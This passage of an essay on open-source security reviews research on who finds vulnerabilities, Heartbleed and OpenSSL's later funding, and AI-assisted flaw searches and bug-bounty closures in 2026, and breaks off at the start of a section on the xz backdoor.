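Results about ordinary bugs may not carry over to security. In 2015 Meneely and two colleagues compared 374,686 bugs in Chromium with 703 vulnerabilities and found only a weak link. The files with the highest density of bugs were not the ones with the highest density of vulnerabilities, according to RIT's abstract.

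### Who finds the vulnerabilities

Alexopoulos and colleagues studied the people who report vulnerabilities, who are closer to what Raymond meant by "eyeballs". They collected credits from security notices and bug databases for Linux, PHP, Apache's web server and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They identified 2,193 reporters, mostly individuals, for 4,756 CVEs, about 84% of the four projects' total.

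About 20% of the reporters made 80% of the reports. Reports were most concentrated at Mozilla, where 22% of reporters made 78% of them, and least concentrated at Apache, where 41% made 59%. Many of the busiest reporters were specialists. Of the 18 people or groups with more than 20 Linux reports each, 13 concentrated on one broad type of flaw. Reporters also tended to keep to one project, and only 83 reported flaws in more than one of the four.

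The less active 80% of reporters still supplied about a fifth of the reports. In Linux and Mozilla, roughly half of each year's reporters had never reported a vulnerability in these projects before. A project that relied only on its established experts would have missed the flaws these people reported, unless the experts had eventually found them.

Only 35% of the reporters had ever changed the project's code. The developer counts in the kernel study therefore miss most of the people who find vulnerabilities and are a poor measure of how many people were looking. Counts of reporters are also incomplete, because they leave out people who searched and found nothing.

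Years with more reporters also had more reported vulnerabilities. This fits the idea that more people find more flaws, but a project with more flaws also gives more people something to report. The data end in January 2021, before AI systems flooded maintainers with reports. These systems could concentrate flaw-finding in a few well-funded groups or let many more newcomers take part.

### What a decisive test would vary

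All these studies observed what projects were already doing. To find out whether more reviewers make code safer, researchers would have to randomly assign the number of reviewers for each change. They could have one person check some changes for security and four people check others, with the same mix of experience in both groups. They would also need a third group of changes, where one person spends as long as the four do together, to tell whether any benefit came from more people or more hours. A separate team would then search all the code equally hard for vulnerabilities.

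A test of whether extra reviewers reduce vulnerabilities would have to be large, because vulnerabilities are rare. If 3% of files would normally be vulnerable and extra reviewers halved that share, researchers would need about 1,500 files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A project the size of Chromium is large enough for this. A smaller test could use planted flaws, although these may be easier to spot than real ones.

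Çalikli and Bacchelli ran an online experiment in which 150 participants reviewed code. They tested whether telling reviewers to focus on security, or giving them a security checklist, changed how many vulnerabilities they detected. They did not test whether adding reviewers had an effect.

Even the larger test would measure only the effect of review, which a closed company can also organise among its own staff. To test openness itself, researchers would need to take a set of similar private programs, publish a random half, and follow both halves for years to see who searched the code for vulnerabilities and what attackers managed to do. No study appears to have tried this, and few companies would agree to have their code published at random.

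## Whether finding flaws makes software safer over time

Even if publishing code attracts more people who look for flaws, their work may not hinder attackers much. It helps substantially only if the program has few enough flaws that repairs remove a meaningful share of them, or if honest searchers tend to find the same flaws that attackers would have used.

If honest searchers fix 50 of a program's 200 flaws, and every flaw is equally hard to find, an attacker needs a third longer to find one of the remaining 150. In a program with 20,000 flaws, the same 50 fixes would make the attacker's search only about a quarter of 1% longer. Both totals are realistic by a rule of thumb from the blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) that release-quality industrial code has one serious security flaw per 3,000 lines. At that rate, a program of 600,000 lines would have 200 such flaws, and one of 60 million lines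 would have 20,000.

### Rescorla's case against publishing flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security consultant Eric Rescorla compared what happens when different people find a flaw first. If an honest researcher reports it, the maker publishes a fix, and attackers who learn of the flaw from the notice break into machines whose owners have not yet patched. If an attacker finds it first, there is also a period of secret attacks before anybody notices. But if the honest researcher keeps quiet, perhaps nobody will ever find the flaw again. Publishing therefore reduces the expected damage only if

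p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

where p is the chance that an attacker would later find the flaw, C_priv is the damage from secret attacks and C_pub is the damage after publication. Rescorla doubted that secret attacks would add even 10% to the total. If they add exactly 10%, p has to be above 91%.

Fast patching weakens this argument, as Rescorla recognised. If automatic updates cut the public damage to a twentieth and left the secret damage unchanged, p would only have to exceed a third. He also noted in a footnote that closed-source vendors may be able to fix flaws quietly, which open-source projects generally can't, so his argument counts more against open projects.

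To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out. If they were, the same amount of searching should find fewer each year. He used a government database to fit curves to the rates at which flaws were discovered in two open and two closed operating systems. The last column of the table shows how long each rate would take to halve, based on his results.

| System | Type | Flaws | Estimated time for the discovery rate to halve |
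|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | Closed | 111 | None (slight rise) |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | Closed | 106 | 8.4 years |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | Open | 39 | 2.1 years |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | Open | 51 | 1.7 years |

The open systems look better, but none of these trends was statistically significant. The margins of error were nearly as large as the estimates, and Rescorla could follow the open systems for only about three years. He also grouped flaws from many programs by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear fall. When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, in a way that exaggerated any decline, he got a half-life of about two and a half years.

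Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding and publishing flaws, but he did not claim to have proved that flaws never run out. He had no measure of how hard people were searching, so growing effort could have hidden a decline in the number of flaws left, as it could in Nguyen and Massacci's browser data.

### Whether flaws ran out in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter used better data to look for a decline in the rate at which flaws are found. They read Rescorla's results as showing no decline in three systems and a doubtful one in Red Hat. They chose to study OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. If the rate was not falling even there, it presumably would not be falling in less careful projects.

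OpenBSD also has a public record of every change to its code, so Ozment and Schechter could date each flaw themselves. They collected 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, then read older versions of the code by hand to see when each flaw first appeared. When unsure, they chose the earliest possible date. They measured each flaw's lifetime up to the first report or attempted repair, whichever came earlier. A failed repair counted because it showed that somebody had found the flaw.

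Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the first version Ozment and Schechter studied. Half of these were found more than 2.6 years after that version's release. The true median time to discovery must be higher, because the study could not include flaws that nobody had found by 2005, and some of the code was older than the release.

Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. Searchers were making the old code safer, but programmers kept adding flaws in newer code, which offset part of the drop. By the paper's counts, reports of all flaws fell only from about 10.4 per six-month release period in the first seven periods to 8.4 in the last eight.

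Of the seven statistical models that Ozment and Schechter tried on the original flaws, only one fitted well. In its usual form, that model is Anderson's K/t formula with an allowance, c, for testing before the study began:

rate = K/(t + c)

The fitted rate fell from one report every 20 days to one every 42 days, which implies c was about 6.7 years. This supports Anderson's view that flaws become rarer with testing, but slowly.

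The paper also uses this model to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, which would leave about 42. That estimate is much less reliable. With constant effort, the formula predicts about 50 more finds over the next seven and a half years, and it never reaches a final total. By the blog's rule of thumb, the first version's ten million lines would have had about 3,400 serious flaws, so the 87 found would be less than 3%. OpenBSD was probably better than typical industrial code, but nobody knows by how much.

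Ozment and Schechter had no measure of effort either, so the number of reports may have fallen because people lost interest in the old code. *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, a later paper by Ozment, criticised most models of this kind for assuming that one discovery has no effect on the next.

### Why longer lifetimes can be good news

A more recent study, *Open Source, Open Threats?* (Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz, 2025), found that flaws were lasting longer. It examined 31,267 reports, from 2017 to January 2025, of flaws in open-source packages, the ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own software. It measured a flaw's lifetime from the release of the first version containing it to the release of the first version without it. The average ranged from 847 days for packages in the Rust language to 1,473 days for those in Ruby. Across all the package collections,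 it rose over the study period from 1,056 days to 1,956, or from about three years to more than five.

Akhavani and colleagues see this as a possible decline in security, but better searching could also cause it. If a project fixes ten flaws that are each a year old, their average lifetime is one year. If it then finds and fixes one that is 27 years old, the average rises to 3.4 years, although the project is now safer. The average can also rise because packages get older. A package first released in 2014 could have a ten-year-old flaw in 2024, but none older than three years in 2017.

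In both studies, many flaws stayed in public code for years before anyone fixed them. This casts doubt on Hoepman and Jacobs's expectation that the early period of high exposure would be short.

### Two people finding the same flaw

Well-intentioned researchers could make even a program with 20,000 flaws safer if they find the same flaws that attackers would have found. Researchers call it rediscovery when two parties independently find the same flaw. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, which makes rediscovery very rare in a large program. He acknowledged that some flaws may be obvious enough for several people to find, while many more stay hidden.

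Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* tested the assumption with Microsoft's security notices from 2002 to 2004. Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. For 14 of them (7.7%), Ozment confirmed from published reports or by writing to the finders that at least two had worked independently. He thought the true rate was higher because the second report had to reach Microsoft before the patch came out, usually within about three months.

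He suggests that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools and concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security. When somebody publishes a new type of flaw, many people also look for other examples. Between August and October 2004, for instance, researchers published 22 flaws in software libraries that handle images.

Two larger studies in 2017 disagreed about how often flaws are independently rediscovered. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 flaws, including some in Android and the Chrome browser, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently at least twice within a year. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* gave a rate of about 5.7% a year, according to a press release quoted by Flashpoint. RAND also found that the average zero-day stayed secret for 6.9 years after its private discovery.

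The two studies could both be right, because they looked at different flaws. Herr and his co-authors used reported flaws in popular programs that many researchers search at once. RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept private, which may be harder to find. If the yearly rates stayed constant, 25% of flaws would have a second finder within five years at RAND's rate, and 56% to 67% at Herr's. With automatic updates, as in the earlier example, publishing would start to do more good than harm once p passed a third, which would take about seven years at RAND's rate and about two at Herr's.

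These figures mostly measure how often honest researchers find the same flaw as someone else. Attackers rarely report what they find, and they may look in different places. In Rescorla's formula, p concerns only attackers, so it could be lower than any of these rates.

The overlap between searches can also help estimate how many flaws a program has. If one team finds 50 flaws and another independently finds 40, they should have about ten in common if the program has 200 flaws (50 × 40 ÷ 200), and probably none if it has 20,000. But different teams tend to find the same easy flaws, so this method tends to underestimate the total. Even with a rediscovery rate of 15%, a program could still have many hard-to-find flaws that nobody has discovered.

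### What AI searches found in 2026

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview included another thorough search of OpenBSD. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw. Separate copies then each took one file, read the code and ran the program to check suspected flaws. Another copy checked the reports and discarded trivial ones.

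The most serious flaw it found in OpenBSD was 27 years old. A computer that receives data in pieces can tell the sender which ranges of the data have arrived. When sending, OpenBSD checked the end of each reported range but not the start. An attacker could give a start about two billion places away from any real value, which made OpenBSD's arithmetic overflow. The number then seemed both below one limit and above another, a combination the code didn't handle. OpenBSD tried to write to a memory location that didn't exist, and the machine crashed.

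The faulty feature dates from 1998, so the flaw went unreported through all or nearly all of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and for about 20 years afterwards. In about 1,000 runs costing less than $20,000 in total, the model found this flaw and produced several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many of the other findings were real vulnerabilities or how old they were. But the search shows that reports may become less frequent only because people have already found the flaws that their current methods can detect. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program that researchers had tested intensively by fuzzing.

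Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mythos Preview found 271 of them, all fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

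An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). Claude Mythos, a stronger model, found 271 flaws soon afterwards, about twelve times as many. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, which could explain part of the increase.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* nevertheless argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Attackers could once spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. If machines can find every flaw that a person can, defenders can remove those flaws too. Mozilla had seen no AI-found flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which suggests that skilled attackers could have found these flaws too.

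If Firefox's flaws are running out, later releases should need fewer fixes. After seven months of repairs, one release in November 2026 still fixed almost 100 CVEs. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because April's covers a whole month and counts individual flaws, and a single CVE can cover several. Microsoft was also still fixing far more flaws in November than a year earlier. A proper test would require Mozilla to run the same model with the same budget on each release, and to count flaws in old code separately from those in new code.

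AI may also make rediscovery more common. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of the model a different file partly because the copies might otherwise have found the same flaw hundreds of times. Attackers who run the same model over the same open code would probably find many of the flaws that defenders find, so each repair is more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker would have used. Pumfleet complained that different AI security tools find different flaws, so this benefit shrinks if attackers use different models.

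Mozilla's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reports, was already affected by repeated discovery of the same flaws. Mozilla reserves a period for its own automated tools to find a flaw first, and it cited an increase in duplicate reports when it extended that period to seven days.

### Recognising a flaw and finding it

The security company AISLE reported that much smaller models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised when given the relevant code and asked what was wrong with it. All eight models tested recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, that let an attacker take control of a machine over a network.

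Recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. For example, a program might have 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A small model might recognise that flaw 90% of the time but also raise false alarms on 5% of the sound functions. It would probably get the right answer if shown only the faulty function, but if it had to check all 10,000, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and somebody would have to work out which warning was real. This is why it matters that Mythos Preview could run the program and test whether the flaws it suspected were real.

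Selecting the code to examine is part of the search for a flaw. The Windows flaw that Microsoft's scanner found involved six source files, and a person who put the relevant parts of those files side by side would already have solved much of the problem. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues point out that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the 1,000 runs would find it.

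The FreeBSD flaw may not have been a completely new discovery either. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a hostile blog post, traces it to University of Michigan code that both MIT and FreeBSD reused. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the faulty version the next year. flyingpenguin claims that Mythos Preview retrieved the old fix from its training data, which is hard to prove. Anyone could have compared the two public copies in the 17 years after FreeBSD imported the code, but apparently nobody did so and told FreeBSD.

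Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview at first to give defenders a head start on repairs. AISLE's result suggests this head start could be short for open code, because an attacker can already run a small model over every file and needs only an easy way to discard the false alarms.

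## Heartbleed and what paid review found afterwards

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections between computers, and in 2014 much of the web ran on it. On 7 April that year its developers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for more than two years. Companies then paid for staff and reviews, so we can compare what people found in the same public code when the project had very little funding and when it had much more.

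### How the flaw worked

One computer can send another a "heartbeat" to check that their connection is still alive. The message contains some text and a number giving the text's length, and the other computer sends the text back. As Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues explain in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, OpenSSL didn't check the number against the text it had received. An attacker could send a four-letter word, give its length as 60,000, and get back the word plus almost 60,000 bytes of whatever came next in the server's memory. That might include other people's passwords or the private key the server uses to prove its identity. The patch made OpenSSL discard any heartbeat whose stated length was too large for the message received.

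The flawed code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011 and reached users in a release the following March. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. Nobody had reported it in the more than two years before these discoveries, which came twelve days apart. Something may have drawn both of them to encryption code that spring, though the timing could be a coincidence. Codenomicon said it came across the flaw while improving one of its tools for testing programs from outside, so finding Heartbleed did not require the source code.

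In *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014), Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, lists the people who missed Heartbleed. The programmer who wrote the code had co-written the heartbeat standard, and the OpenSSL team reviewed his work. Multinational companies and government agencies used OpenSSL, and the academics who had studied it closely would have been proud to find such a flaw. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught the bug, but by Marquess's account the OpenSSL team's review had missed it. A reviewer who only checked whether heartbeats worked would have seen nothing wrong.

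Automated tools were not much help either. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) found that OpenSSL's change history mentions fixes prompted by Coverity's scanner until January 2009, and not again until May 2014. OpenSSL added the heartbeat code during that gap. The scanner might have missed the flaw anyway, because tools of the time had trouble with flaws of this kind.

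### Exposure and repair

Many sites patched before anyone could count them, so Durumeric and colleagues could only estimate that between 24% and about 55% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular had been vulnerable. For the upper limit, they found that 60% of these sites supported heartbeats two days after the announcement, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected. For the lower limit, they used support for two newer versions of the encryption protocol, which OpenSSL had added in the same release as the heartbeat. Before the announcement, about 33% of the sites in a monthly survey supported one of these versions, and 73% of those ran affected server software.

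They also identified 74 kinds of affected devices and software packages, including firewalls, printers, security cameras and a till system for pizza shops. Many were commercial products whose makers had built in OpenSSL. Those companies' programmers could read the source code and had customers to protect, but they missed the flaw too.

The biggest sites patched fast. After 22 hours only five of the top 100 were still vulnerable, and after 48 hours none were. Across the top million, 11.5% of encrypted sites were vulnerable after two days and 3.1% still were on 4 June. There was little progress after the first two weeks.

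Patching also didn't help if attackers had already copied a site's key. To be safe, a site had to create a new key and replace its certificate, the document that links the key to the site's name. Of the sites that were still vulnerable after two days, 73% patched within a month but only 10% replaced their certificates, and 14% of those reused the old key, which made the replacement pointless. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that under 27% of vulnerable certificates had been replaced after three weeks. This rate is higher probably because the paper includes more of the careful sites that acted in the first two days.

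Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, Durumeric and colleagues emailed a random half of the contacts for machines that were still vulnerable, and left the other half until later. After eight days, 39.5% of the first group had begun patching, compared with 26.8% of the second. All 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about Heartbleed. Most often, they had overlooked the machines or had no direct control over them.

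Researchers found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed in recorded traffic from four networks before the flaw was announced, and the first attempt came less than 22 hours afterwards. By the end of April they had seen 5,948 attempts from 692 computers, though two-thirds of the attempts came from one public service that tested sites for the flaw. The recordings make widespread attacks before the announcement unlikely, but they cover only parts of the preceding two years, so they can't rule out a quiet attack on a chosen server.

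This looks like the pattern Rescorla feared, in which the visible attacks follow publication. But his argument for keeping quiet applies only to flaws that nobody else is likely to find. Codenomicon found Heartbleed twelve days after Google did, and an attacker could have found it too.

### What OpenSSL lived on

Marquess says the foundation that raised money for OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. That would pay for about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code, according to an essay in ACM Queue.

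The comparison is a little unfair, because donations were not the foundation's main income. It also sold support contracts and programming work at $250 an hour, although its revenue had never reached $1 million in a year. When Heartbleed became public, the foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to carry out. Customers almost always paid for something specific, such as a new feature, and very few contracts covered reviewing or tidying the existing code. US Defense Department agencies had spent a decade supporting government certifications of an OpenSSL component, but Marquess says this did nothing for the overall quality of the software.

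Marquess counts one person, Stephen Henson, who worked on OpenSSL without another job, while Walden counts no full-time developers. Nearly 1,500 reported issues were unanswered, the project had no policy for handling vulnerabilities, and it was still supporting a version from 2005.

In the week after the announcement, about 200 donors gave roughly $9,000 in total, enough for 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate. Marquess thanked them and wrote that the companies and governments that relied on OpenSSL should be paying for it. He wanted at least six full-time developers.

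### A closed flaw from the same year

Another serious flaw had survived in public encryption code before Heartbleed. In 2006 the Debian project, which distributes a version of Linux, accidentally broke the random number generator in its copy of OpenSSL. Until somebody noticed in 2008, Debian systems could produce only a few hundred thousand different keys, few enough for an attacker to list them all.

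Closed encryption code had such flaws too. Microsoft's web server uses Windows' own encryption library, Schannel, so it was safe from Heartbleed unless another device handled its encryption. But in November 2014 Microsoft patched a flaw in Schannel, CVE-2014-6321, that could let an attacker run code on a Windows server by sending it specially made packets. This was potentially worse than Heartbleed, which only let attackers read a server's memory. The flaw affected every version of Windows that Microsoft then supported, back to Server 2003, so customers may have been running the faulty code for as long as eleven years. Outsiders cannot tell exactly when the flaw was introduced because Microsoft's change history is private.

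Microsoft had far more money than OpenSSL and could pay people to review its code, yet a critical flaw may have stayed in its encryption library several times as long as Heartbleed did in OpenSSL. This makes it hard to blame Heartbleed on OpenSSL being open source, or to assume that a well-paid closed-source team would have avoided such a mistake. One flaw in each library is too little evidence to judge which had more flaws.

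### What changed at OpenSSL

The Linux Foundation responded to Heartbleed by setting up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, through which companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft paid for work on important open-source projects. According to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the call for Werner Kochs everywhere*, the initiative funded Henson and another key maintainer, Andy Polyakov, and paid for the OpenSSL team's first meeting in 15 years. It also commissioned an audit, and donations paid for two more developers. From July 2014, a core member had to approve every change. By December, the project had fifteen members, four of them full-time.

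Walden compared the project before and after. His vulnerability counts run to the end of 2019:

| | Before 2014 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published vulnerabilities | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Average per year | 4.0 | 30.3 | 7.3 |
| Average severity (CVSS) | 5.6 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

In three of OpenSSL's first 21 years, 91 flaws were published, more than half the total for the period. Only five of them were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86, including Heartbleed, had been in public code that few people were examining.

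In the last period, people reported about as many flaws a year as in the four years before Heartbleed, which averaged 7.0. By then the project was testing its code much more thoroughly, so a similar number of finds probably means that fewer flaws remained. The flaws were also less severe, with an average score of 4.2 compared with 5.5 in those four years, although 22 flaws is a small sample.

For the other measures, Walden fitted one trend line to the months before a chosen date and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. At the time of Heartbleed, changes to the code rose from about 46 a month to about 169. The clean-up of the code began in February 2015. The program shrank by 12,260 statements, or 10.8%, and its average complexity, measured by the number of paths through the code, fell by 7.3%. Much of the deleted code supported obsolete computers or old, insecure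 forms of encryption, and deleting it removed any vulnerabilities it contained.

Some of the other improvements may matter less for security. The maximum depth of instructions nested inside other instructions fell from 13 levels to 7 in the month the team reformatted the whole program, and reformatting should change how code looks rather than what it does. Walden also picked February 2015 partly because he could see the jump in his graphs, so finding a jump there is less convincing. The number of automated tests of individual functions, a simpler measure, rose from 42 in the version current at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in 2019.

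Walden's study can't separate the effect of money from that of fame, because OpenSSL gained both in April 2014. Only 51 people had contributed code to OpenSSL in the 16 years before Heartbleed. In the next five and a half years, 554 did, though 331 of them made only one change. Security researchers also had a new reason to look for flaws in the library, because it was now well known. Walden studied only OpenSSL and didn't compare it with a similar library that had received attention but no funding, or funding but no attention.

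### What the audits found and missed

The Core Infrastructure Initiative funded the Open Crypto Audit Project's 2016 audit of OpenSSL 1.1.0. Walden reports that the auditors read code, ran fuzzers and found two flaws that might let an attacker run code and two that might let an attacker crash a server. Only one entry in OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits the auditors. Some of their findings may have turned out not to be exploitable, or the OpenSSL team may have fixed them without a separate notice.

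The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranges security reviews, organised another for OpenSSL 1.1.1. The reviewers concentrated on a new encryption protocol and changes to the random number generator, and found two flaws that could crash a server. The OpenSSL team fixed both before the release. Finding flaws before release is probably the best use of an audit, because no user is exposed to them, but flaws found this way hardly show up in vulnerability counts.

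People reported 91 flaws in OpenSSL in 2014–2016. Two audits produced a few findings each, so most of the reports must have come from the maintainers, outside researchers and automated testing.

The Open Crypto Audit Project had begun with TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program whose anonymous authors published their source code. After the 2013 leaks about US government surveillance, many users wanted to know whether it contained a backdoor, and donors gave tens of thousands of dollars for an audit. The first phase, published a week after Heartbleed was disclosed, covered the Windows driver and the code that starts an encrypted computer. The second, published a year later, covered the cryptography. Both phases found ordinary weaknesses but no evidence of a backdoor.

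In September 2015 James Forshaw, a Google researcher who specialised in flaws in Windows drivers, reported two more in TrueCrypt's driver. The more serious one let anyone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of the machine. It did not break the encryption of a stolen disk, which was what most donors cared about. But the first phase of the review had covered the driver, so paid experts with access to the source had missed both flaws.

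An audit therefore answers its sponsors' question reasonably well for the version they submit. It is weak evidence that the code has no other flaws, and it goes out of date as soon as the code changes.

### Testing that never stops

Since 2016, Google's OSS-Fuzz service has tested open-source projects for free, retesting them as they change. Before it can test a part of a library, somebody has to write a short program, called a fuzz target, that passes the fuzzer's input to that part. By 2025, Google said OSS-Fuzz had helped find more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

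Fuzzing's contribution to OpenSSL is harder to measure. Only 16 of the library's 177 published vulnerabilities have a recorded discovery method. It was fuzzing in all 16 cases, and nine of the records mention OSS-Fuzz. But people who use an automated tool may be more likely to mention their method than people who read the code, so fuzzing's share of all 177 could be much lower.

A fuzzer also cannot find flaws in code that its targets never reach. In 2024 Google had an AI model write new fuzz targets for open-source projects, and these uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in an obscure part of OpenSSL's cryptography, where unusual input could make the program write outside its own area of memory. Google thought the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that the human-written targets could not have reached it.

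If that dating is right, the flaw survived Heartbleed's publicity, the clean-up, two audits and years of continuous fuzzing. OpenSSL rated it low severity because few programs accept that kind of input from untrusted sources. The auditors may never have been asked to examine that part of the code. Years of paid work evidently did not remove every flaw from the library, though they may have removed most of the dangerous ones.

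### Bounties and the reports of 2026

The sponsor of a bounty programme pays nothing for searches that fail. Curl had one of the best-documented programmes. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) says that between April 2019 and January 2026 the programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. Most of the money came from a sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty.

That is a little over $1,000 per vulnerability. In an earlier account covering the first five and a half years, Stenberg counted 477 reports, of which 73 were real vulnerabilities, 92 were ordinary bugs and 311 were neither. Only three of the vulnerabilities were high severity and none was critical. Anyone could take part, but five people earned 44 of the 69 rewards curl had paid by then, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, earned 25. A few specialists also did most of the useful work among the vulnerability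 reporters whom Alexopoulos and colleagues studied.

The rewards were cheap, but reading the reports took a lot of time. Stenberg writes that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours each. At the low end, three people spending half an hour each, that is an hour and a half per report. When 15% of reports were real, the team spent about ten hours reading for every vulnerability it found. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, which raised the time to more than 30 hours. Some of the team had only about three hours a week for curl.

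Stenberg blames people who submitted convincing AI-written reports of invented flaws. He also suspects that earlier researchers had already found the easier flaws, which would lower the share of real reports even if nobody used AI. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send bad ones. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had seen no such rise in reports over the previous year, and Stenberg could not say why curl was worse off.

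curl kept receiving good reports after it stopped paying for them, and Stenberg described a flood of them in April. That does not prove that the bounty had been unnecessary, because AI models had improved in the same months. *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, a blog post that quotes a Swedish trade site, says that he already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports when he ended the programme. The same kind of tool was producing both useful and useless reports, and somebody still had to read them all to tell them apart.

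Other programmes closed or narrowed during the year. The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions at the end of March, and Nextcloud, which makes open-source file-sharing software, suspended its payments because of illegitimate AI-generated reports, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

In March Google began to require stronger proof for some reports to its open-source programme, such as a test in OSS-Fuzz that reproduces the flaw, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). This evidently did not help enough, because from 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products through the programme, which covers projects such as the Go programming language. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that "the vast majority" were not valid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force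 Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026).

The closure is narrower than some headlines suggested. The programme, which has paid $100 to $31,337 per report, still accepts reports about how Google builds and distributes its open-source code, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and is meanwhile directing people to its other bounties and to a scheme that rewards improvements to the code. It paid a record $17.1 million across its bounty programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek.

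Paying for improvements may suit the new conditions better. Stenberg complained that many reporters argued at length about a finding but never wrote a fix, and he found proposed changes to curl much easier to handle than reports. Automated tests can check a change before anyone reads it, but they can't do much to screen out a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

In March 2026, a group including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to two Linux Foundation security initiatives, partly to help maintainers deal with poor AI-generated bug reports, according to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026). In 2014 companies had paid mainly because nobody was looking at OpenSSL, but by 2026 they were paying because maintainers were getting more reports than they could handle.

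### Whether openness or money made the difference

Publishing OpenSSL's source code was not enough to get its flaws found. At least 86 of them were in the public code before Heartbleed, and companies with good reason to look for them had missed them. Customers' spending on features and certifications did not help much either. The library improved once several people were paid to review and repair it and many outsiders had become interested. This supports funding maintenance, although we cannot tell from Walden's study how much of the improvement would have happened through publicity alone.

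A closed company can pay for the same work, as Microsoft did with its AI-assisted searches in 2026. OpenSSL's recovery is therefore better evidence for paid review than for openness.

Openness did give people options that customers of a closed product would not have had. Google patched its own servers on the day Mehta found Heartbleed, eleven days before it told OpenSSL's developers. Within months, Google and the OpenBSD project had each started their own version of the library and begun removing old code. TrueCrypt's developers abandoned the program in 2014, so when Forshaw reported flaws in it the next year, the developers of VeraCrypt, a successor built from the same code, released the fixes.

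But openness also made it easy for everyone to leave others to pay for maintenance. Anderson had warned that users might leave testing to each other, and companies that sold products containing OpenSSL did so for years. A closed vendor can charge every customer for maintenance, even if it then spends the money on something else. OpenSSL still has to persuade people to pay. On its *Sponsorship and Donations* page, it asks users to buy support contracts or become sponsors, and it reserves the top level of recognition for those who give at least $75,000 a year.

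## The xz backdoor and sabotage in closed products

OpenSSL's developers introduced flaws by accident. Someone who wants to plant a flaw can join an open project without meeting anyone, but to alter a closed product they normally need a job at the company or a way into its network. The best-documented attempt on an open project is the xz backdoor, which became public in March 2024.

xz compresses files, and most Linux systems include it. The saboteur was really after OpenSSH, the program through which administrators log in to servers from elsewhere. OpenSSH doesn't use xz itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other versions of Linux modify it so that it can report to the system's service manager, and this modification also loads xz's library. Code hidden in a compression tool could therefore run inside the program that decides who may log in.

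### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

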